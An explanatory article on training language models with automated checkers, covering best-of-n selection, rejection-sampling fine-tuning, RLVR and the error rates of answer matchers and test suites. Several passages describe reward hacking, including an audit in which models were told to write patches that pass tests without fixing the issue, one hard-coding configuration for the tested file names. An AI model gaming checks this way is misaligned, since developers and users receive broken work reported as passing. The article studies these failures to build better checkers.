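# Generate-and-verify training: best-of-n selection, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

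## Generators, checkers and three ways to use a verdict

Generate-and-verify methods improve a language model's answers using a separate program, called the checker, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model writes several candidate answers to a problem, and the checker accepts or rejects each one. The checker might be a test suite or a script that compares the final number with an answer key. Developers use the verdicts either to pick an answer or to train the model further.

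Generate-and-verify training relies on the fact that checking an answer often takes less work and is more reliable than producing one. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku and crossword puzzles, which take a long time to solve but moments to check. A starker example came in July 2026, when work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. To confirm the counterexample, one computes a single determinant, which is −2, and then checks that the map sends three points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's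 new. Tao also thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map, since well over a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs step by step).

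*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a checker can be used as a generator of sorts, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. Generating is then harder than checking only because it requires this search. Whether a clever enough method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Checking an answer is usually easier than generating one, but not always. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can generate it can also check a candidate by comparing the two. If many answers are correct, the generator needs only one of them, perhaps an easy one, while the checker has to judge every borderline case. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

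Measurements on language models mostly show that judging a solution is easier than producing one, as expected. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and checked their judgments against those of human annotators. The models judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps, though the comparison somewhat favors judging, since random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no judgments right. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measured the number of tokens (words or word fragments) used on 181 mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an older model, reached the same accuracy whether it solved the problems itself or judged the attempts of a much smaller model, but it used 483 tokens per problem as solver and 193 as judge. Both experiments used language models as judges; a programmed checker,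 where one exists, usually needs even less computation.

### Sampling from a model and changing it

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. Drawing tokens one after another produces a complete answer, called a sample, and drawing again usually produces a different one.

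Temperature controls how varied the samples are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread them out. The best setting depends on how many samples the model gets, because extra samples only help if they differ from one another. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that for one small version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, 0.2 worked best with a single sample and 0.8 with a hundred.

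Fine-tuning changes the model's probability distribution over answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token, and calculus gives the direction to adjust the model's parameters to increase that sum. A small move in that direction is a gradient step. It makes the chosen text more likely, but it also changes the probabilities of other texts, including answers to other prompts, because they all depend on the same parameters. As a result, a skill can carry over to new problems, as developers often want, but training on one task can also damage performance on another.

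The base model is the model before the training under discussion. It can be a raw text predictor trained on web pages and books, or a chat model that has already had several rounds of tuning.

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy with the KL divergence. For each sample from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policy has not changed. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers to a prompt are correct, and training removes the wrong ones while leaving the correct ones in their old proportions. Each correct answer is then four times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39.

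### One task, eight samples

One small programming task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The checker is a set of tests that each run the function on a list and compare the output with the known answer. For the list 5, 5, 4, the function should return 4. A common mistake is to sort the list from largest to smallest and take the second item, which gives 5.

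Say that the model's pass rate on this task, the probability p that one sample is correct, is 0.25. Developers draw eight samples, the tests run, and two programs pass. Assume for now that the tests make no mistakes. Here is what each of the three methods does with the eight verdicts:

- Best-of-n selection returns one of the two passing programs to the user and leaves the model as it was.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) throws away the six failures and fine-tunes the model on the two programs that passed.
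- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the verdicts into rewards, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and updates the model to make high-reward samples likelier (in algorithms such as GRPO, by comparing the eight with one another), then draws new samples from the updated model and repeats.

Best-of-n selection generates eight samples for every question and needs the tests at that moment. RFT and RLVR do their extra sampling and testing during training. They are meant to raise p so that one sample is enough later, when tests may not be available.

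At p = 0.25, a batch of eight samples contains two correct programs on average, but the number varies from batch to batch. The chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. For this task, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is about 0.68 and pass@8 is about 0.90, so about one batch in ten contains no correct program.

Researchers have to estimate p, and putting the observed pass fraction into the formula gives values that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples, with n larger than k, and counted the c correct ones. They then computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the fraction of all groups of k samples from the n that contain at least one success, and it is an unbiased estimate.

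Pass rates vary widely between problems. Chen and colleagues print three tasks from their benchmark on which Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Under the formula, ten samples give an 84% chance of solving the middle task but only a 5% chance of solving the hardest, which rises to 39% with a hundred samples. Over the whole benchmark of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.288, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. The shortfall comes from the problems on which Codex almost never wrote a correct program. Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out a correct sample; Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the best of k samples with an oracle that knows the tests.

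### Programmed checkers and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an earlier and better-known way to train language models than reinforcement learning with checkers. Its reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formula, which Liu and colleagues derive, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A scores 2 points higher, they prefer it about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so no particular score means "correct". Adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

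Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two prompts. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and scoring the reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, on which people differ. The second asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three assertions, including one that the tenth number is 55, are enough to check the function, so no one needs to collect preferences first.

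A policy trained heavily against a learned reward model can drift towards answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks when it trained the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It based the accuracy rewards for those tasks on an answer key and test cases. It did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where it had no program to check the answers, but it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict on school mathematics problems. Using the verdict alone gave better results on those problems, and the combination made average scores across other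 tasks noisier.

Programmed checkers can still be gamed, because tests, too, are only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book's course describes current training as a mix of checks, written grading rubrics and other rewards, and says the clean distinction between them is a teaching device that is rare in practice.

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3*, a set of openly documented models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model in the standard RLHF objective with a checking function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. The objective also subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. They used about 30,000 prompts, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions a program can verify. According to Lambert, the team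 first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because many programs can pass the same tests, so there is no single true answer. The idea was older, and Lambert and colleagues present their method as a simpler version of earlier work. The gains were small. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

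*DeepSeek-R1* popularized the method in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a raw text predictor, drew 16 samples per question at temperature 1, and rewarded correct final answers and a fixed output format. During training, single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that this kind of training could work, but DeepSeek published its recipe and the model's weights. Lambert describes the entire industry turning to the approach soon afterwards.

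### What might limit the gain

A jump like that invites the question of how far the method can go, and there are three different places where it could stop.

One limit is the model's own supply of answers, because these methods can only favour answers the model has written. On the Codex task with a pass rate of 0.005, about 4% of eight-sample batches would contain a correct program. In the other 96%, best-of-n would have no correct program to return and RFT would have none to train on. In RLVR, Lambert notes, a problem the model never solves or always solves produces no gradient, because there is no contrast between samples to learn from. Many developers therefore keep only training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

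Another is error in the checker. If the tests for the second-largest-value task include no list with repeated numbers, the sort-and-take-second program passes. This is a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, as when a mathematics checker looks for the result in one format and the model has written it in another. Lambert and colleagues found that looking for the answer in more places raised reported scores on one benchmark by up to 10 points. An error can do more damage in training than in a single selection, because each update may make the mistaken kind of answer more common.

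The last is what the checker leaves out. A test suite's coverage is the part of a program's quality that it tests, and a suite can be right about every program it runs and still have incomplete coverage. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists qualities that the usual pass-or-fail tests miss, including security, maintainability, readability and efficiency. DeepSeek had this problem with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reward covered the final answer and the format, and the model's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, although this slightly reduced performance.

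## What answer matchers, compilers and test suites check, and how often they err

### Answer matchers

For mathematics problems, the checker is usually an answer matcher, a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. It first extracts the answer from the response, typically by looking for a LaTeX "boxed" command that the model was prompted to use. It then normalizes the text by removing things that don't affect the meaning, such as dollar signs and stray spaces, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the key.

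Answer matchers differ in what they count as equivalent to the key. If the key is 1/2, a string comparison accepts only "1/2". A numerical comparison also accepts 0.5 and any other number within a set tolerance. An algebraic comparison uses a computer algebra program to subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, so it can match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1. Some matchers try all three and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. None of these comparisons checks the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by faulty steps passes.

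Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three popular open-source matchers err. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected answers from several models. GPT-4o labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On answers from the strongest model, every matcher had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. Recall, the share of correct answers that a matcher accepts, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 across the four sets. The matcher that relies mainly on comparing strings did worst. One correct answer was rejected because it gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

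In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times. A widely used matcher rejected 226,000 properly formatted answers, which two other language models then marked again. Both models judged 38.5% of the rejected answers correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed about only one. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

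The two results are compatible, because Huang and colleagues divide by the number of correct answers and Xu and colleagues by the number of rejected ones. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 answers right, a matcher that has a recall of 0.90 and never accepts a wrong answer will reject 85 correct answers and all 150 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. If a better model gets 950 right, the same matcher rejects 95 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Huang and colleagues also found that recall itself is lower on answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

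Both audits needed someone to decide which answers were right. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change the meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so any rejection had to be an error. Four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from the Math-Verify library, set to look for LaTeX in one case and plain expressions in the other. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX setting's failures. For example, it could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a period.

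These percentages do not measure how many correct answers a matcher rejects in practice, because models write some variants more often than others. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four were not tested on exactly the same list. The audit does show that two laboratories can give the same answers different scores just by configuring the matcher differently.

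The configuration that tries string, numerical and algebraic comparison in turn gave only correct verdicts on the rewrites, but it failed to parse 12.7% of them and gave no verdict on those. A training program that treats a crash as a failure would still penalize those answers. The configuration also accepted some wrong answers, because its numerical test allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. If the key to a counting problem was 10,000, for example, the wrong answer 10,001 passed. Xin found that the configuration accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller.

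Some published error rates come from deliberately difficult cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that Math-Verify agreed with the true labels on only 5.95% of 168 examples. The researchers had picked examples on which it disagreed with a language-model judge, OpenAI's o3. The result shows that o3 was nearly always right when the two disagreed, but it doesn't measure how often Math-Verify errs on ordinary answers.

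### Compilers

A first check for code is whether the program compiles. A compiler parses the text according to the language's grammar. In statically typed languages, it also checks that types match, for example that a function expecting a list does not receive a number. It will catch a missing bracket or a misspelled variable name, but it does not check whether the program does its task. The faulty second-largest function that sorts the list and takes the second item compiles, and so does a function that returns 0 for every list. Compiling establishes even less for Python, the language of most of the benchmarks below, because Python checks most names and types only when the line in question runs.

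Developers therefore tend to combine compilation with tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes CoTran, which translates programs from one language to another. Its reward uses compilation as evidence of valid syntax and tests as evidence that the translation behaves like the original. When no program passes the tests, a compile check can still separate runnable programs from broken ones.

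### Test suites

A test suite, like the one for the second-largest-value task, runs the program on chosen inputs in a sandbox, which isolates faulty or malicious code from the rest of the machine. The suite stops any program that takes too long. The program normally has to pass every test.

Changes to existing software need two groups of tests. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects, a model must write a patch, an edit to the project's code that resolves the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that one group of tests should go from failing to passing once the patch is applied. The other group already passes and should keep passing, which indicates that the patch has not broken something else.

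Tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there are none, a point that Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, credit to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A program that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval, the 164-task benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex, is a good example. The task was to return the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorts the shared elements, but then converts them to a Python set, a data structure that does not keep its contents in order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show three HumanEval tests that it passes and a fourth, which they added, that it fails:

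| First list | Second list | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The program passes the first three by luck. The standard Python interpreter keeps a small set in a table with eight slots, and the number n normally goes into slot n mod 8. Numbers from 0 to 7 therefore come out sorted, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first.

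HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per task, which Liu and colleagues expanded to 764 in HumanEval+. If a faulty program gives the wrong output on a fraction f of inputs, it passes m randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − f)^m. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten tests about 60% of the time but almost never passes 764. One that fails on one input in a thousand passes ten tests 99% of the time and 764 tests 47% of the time. Good test writers catch more faults than random inputs would by targeting likely trouble spots, such as empty lists and repeated values, but a program with a rare enough fault can still pass a very large suite.

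On the larger suite, GPT-4's score with one program per task fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed HumanEval failed. Across 26 models, the largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 with random sampling and 28.9% for pass@100. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones.

### Wrong patches that pass

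Tests for a large software project leave more room for error. In Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, language models try to write patches that pass a task's tests without resolving the issue. The tests accepted a known-wrong patch on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. The best-known figure, about 28.5%, comes from an early version of the audit. Xin cites it, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Rajan has since lowered it because, on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only "wrong" patches that passed were exact or trivially changed copies of the real fix.

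The corrected audit compares each passing patch with the reference patch, the fix the benchmark treats as correct. A patch counts against the tests only if it behaves differently from the reference on extra inputs. One such patch set the required configuration only for the exact file names in the tests. The attacker in this version of the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. The attacker's success rate depends heavily on the model used. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs, or 32.0% when it could not see the reference.

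A patch that behaves differently from the reference can still be a valid fix, because an issue may not specify all of the behavior. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's to 21.8%. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

All of these patches came from a model that was trying to beat the tests. Rajan checked how often ordinary attempts pass but are wrong, using solutions that developers had selected for passing their tests and used to train an open coding agent. Of 873 solutions, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the issue describes. A language model reviewed the solutions that differed and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. It judged most of the others to differ only in harmless ways, such as ordering or formatting. In a newer collection from NVIDIA,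 the share judged wrong was 2.3%, which Rajan regards as a lower bound.

*TestJack* (2026) presents a tool that writes new tests for solutions that have already passed, and it finds many more errors. Rajan reports that it refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The gap is widest on DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, where the tool refuted 43.5% of passing attempts and Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%). The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan confirmed an error only if the patch differed from the reference on a stated requirement and was judged wrong in three model reviews. The estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say how common wrong passes are on tasks of this kind.

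Test suites also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. When it introduced SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had already warned that tests are often too specific, as when a test expects a function name that the issue never mentions. OpenAI later recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. According to Rajan, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

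### Why the errors run in opposite directions

An answer matcher accepts an answer only if one of its rules shows that the answer equals the key. A correct answer can be written in many forms, and the matcher rejects any form its rules don't cover. Wrong answers rarely equal the key by chance. A test suite accepts a program unless one of its tests exposes a fault, so missing tests can let through a faulty program that is right on the inputs in the suite.

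The same account explains the exceptions. A loose numerical tolerance accepts some wrong answers, and an overly specific test requires something that the task didn't. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on which family it belongs to.

The errors an audit finds also depend on what it examines, so OpenAI's and Rajan's audits can both be right about the same benchmark. OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, where wrongful rejections are concentrated. Rajan examined patches that had passed, so the only possible error was a wrongful acceptance.

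If a reference is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts ones that repeat the mistake. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One was meant to recognize valid dates but lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests had caught the error.

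### Repairing a checker

The easiest way to improve answer matchers is to clean up the text more thoroughly, because Xin traced many failures to spaces and punctuation. Another is to have a small language model recheck only the rejected answers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised recall by about three points with little loss of precision, although such a model can accept some nonsense answers as correct.

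Test suites need more and better inputs. To build HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, asked for difficult inputs, and got about 30 per task. A program then made about 1,000 more by randomly mutating these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing or repeating a list item. They ran a corrected reference solution on each input to get the expected output. For about half of the tasks, they also specified which inputs are valid, so that a program would not fail for mishandling an input that the task rules out.

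The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When Liu and colleagues cut the 764 tests per task to about 16, GPT-4's score rose only from 76.2% to 78.0%. Most of the benefit came from keeping tests that had caught wrong programs written by other models. When they kept only enough tests to run every branch of code that the full suite ran, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original 88.4%.

A test can run a line of code without checking what it does. Huang, Harman and colleagues give the example of a test that only requires a function to return something. Such a test may run most of the function but barely distinguish correct behavior from faulty behavior. Mutation testing is a better measure of a test suite. It makes many slightly broken copies of a correct program, for example by replacing "<" with "≤", and measures the fraction that at least one test catches.

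The same idea works for checkers that grade data instead of code. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in known ways, such as scaling the values or adding noise. The graders for five of the tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan had replaced other results with "not a number".

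Language models can write repair tests, but many of these tests are faulty. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches already found, then ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Rajan examined six faulty tests and found causes that included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behavior. Adding such tests to a suite would block some wrong patches but also reject correct ones.

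Discarding every test that the reference fails removes this problem, but the wrong patch may still pass some of the remaining tests, which then block nothing. A language model's judgments were a poor way to spot these. In a run without the reference check, they counted seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of the audit had relied on such judgments to report nine of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. The reliable procedure is to run each new test on both the reference and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data.

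This procedure still relies on the reference solution. A correct solution may differ from the reference in ways the task allows, and tests modeled on the reference alone will reject it. *TestJack* therefore derives its tests from the task description and uses the reference only to confirm them. It also runs the benchmark's tests on the unpatched code, because a test that passes without any fix can't show whether a fix works.

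Test suites can still accept wrong patches after careful manual repair. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired version twice each, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and confirmed that wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of the tasks.

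## Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a system samples n answers to a question, runs the checker on each and returns one that passes. If several pass, it can return the first or a random one, and the chance of being correct is the same. If none pass, it can return nothing or a failed answer. If the checker gives scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

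With a perfect checker, the success rate is pass@n. For a pass rate p of 0.25, eight samples give a success rate of about 90%, and for p = 0.05, 64 samples give about 96%. Harder problems need more samples, roughly in proportion to 1/p. Reaching 90% takes about 45 samples at p = 0.05 and 230 at p = 0.01.

### Which answers come out

A pass-or-fail checker does not rank correct answers. Suppose 20% of a model's programs for a task are correct but clumsy, 5% are correct and neat, and the rest are wrong. Four out of five correct programs the system returns will be clumsy, however many samples it draws.

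As n grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. If the base model passes with probability p, each passing answer becomes 1/p times as likely in this limit as it was under the base model. The KL divergence from the base model therefore approaches ln(1/p), which is 1.39 at p = 0.25 and 3.00 at p = 0.05.

Many papers instead use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which depends on the number of samples n but not on the pass rate. It assumes that every possible answer has a different score. If answers are ranked from 0 to 1, so that an answer at rank u outscores a share u of what the model writes, a single sample is equally likely to fall at any rank. For the best of n samples to fall near u, one sample has to land there and the other n − 1 have to land lower, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1).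 The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n samples, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. For this model, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

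The bound is nearly exact when each possible answer is very improbable and has its own score, as when a reward model scores long texts. A pass-or-fail checker gives every correct answer the same score, so further samples change nothing once one has passed. In the programming task with p = 0.25, if the system returns a random failure when nothing passes, the divergence with eight samples is 0.95 and the bound is 1.20. With 64 samples, the divergence has levelled off at 1.39, but the bound has risen to 3.17.

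### Sampling on a large scale

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 samples.

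The share of problems solved often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. On any one problem, the chance that every sample fails falls exponentially with the number of samples, which is much faster. The overall share rises more slowly because it averages over problems with very different pass rates, and each tenfold increase in samples adds another group of harder problems to those solved.

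The 56% on SWE-bench Lite depends on an unusually good checker, because the benchmark's own tests both selected the patch and graded it. Developers fixing a new issue do not have those tests. Brown and colleagues also measured selection without the answer key on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote the correct final answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected answers by picking the most common one or using a reward model, the method that improved most over the same range went only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting fails when the model writes some wrong answer more often than the correct one.

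### The ceiling from wrong answers that pass

A programmed checker can find a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, which a vote among the samples would miss. But if the checker also accepts some wrong answers, those errors limit the success rate no matter how many samples the system draws.

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is correct and accepted with probability p × TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. Rejecting one sample has no effect on the next, so if the system resamples until something passes, the probability that the accepted answer is correct is

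p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

This ceiling does not depend on the number of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that with a limited budget of n samples, the success rate is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes the checker. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Pass rate | 8 samples, perfect checker | 8 samples, 5% FPR | 64 samples, perfect checker | 64 samples, 5% FPR | Ceiling at 5% FPR |
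|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 81% | nearly 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 29% | 96% | 51% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 7% | 47% | 16% | 17% |

With eight samples on a hard problem, the verifier's errors make little difference, because usually none of the samples is correct. The errors matter far more with 64 samples, where they cut the success rate from 96% to 51% at a pass rate of 0.05.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 20 for this checker. At a pass rate of p = 0.01, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99. To be 90% sure that an accepted answer is correct at that pass rate, a developer would need a checker that accepts no more than about one in every 900 wrong answers.

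False negatives do less harm than false positives. If a checker rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy can still approach 100%, though the system needs about twice as many samples. If the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, rejecting half of the correct ones lowers the maximum accuracy at p = 0.25 from 87% to 77%.

### Measuring the ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They chose programs using each benchmark's original tests, then checked them for correctness with the expanded HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. They tested models ranging from small ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, drawing at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

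Among the programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For some models, this share was so large that unlimited sampling could not match a single sample from GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

In another experiment, a correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost up to eight, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best number of samples was often small, even though drawing more carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. For some models, including Code Llama, the best number was much higher when penalties were low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

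Later samples are riskier because easy tasks usually have a passing program by then. In a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy, and a sampled program is correct 87% of the time on these and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, so a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. If the first sample fails the tests, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. With a penalty of two points for a wrong program, drawing a second sample then loses points on average.

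Iyengar reanalyzed these samples and found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Weaker models can still have more errors among their passing programs, because they write more wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weaker model is right 10% of the time and only 2% of its wrong programs pass, about 15% of its passing programs are wrong. A developer who switches models therefore has to measure the checker's false-positive rate again.

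The ceiling varies by task. Iyengar found that the public tests for most CodeContests problems accepted no wrong programs, but the tests for a few problems accepted many.

Running a fallible checker several times does not always raise the ceiling. A test suite normally repeats its verdict, but language models used as judges may disagree. Iyengar compared a single call to a judge, drawn at random from a pool of eight, with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On 500 MATH problems, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. The ceiling depends on the ratio of these rates, so it barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Using nine calls cut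 the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points.

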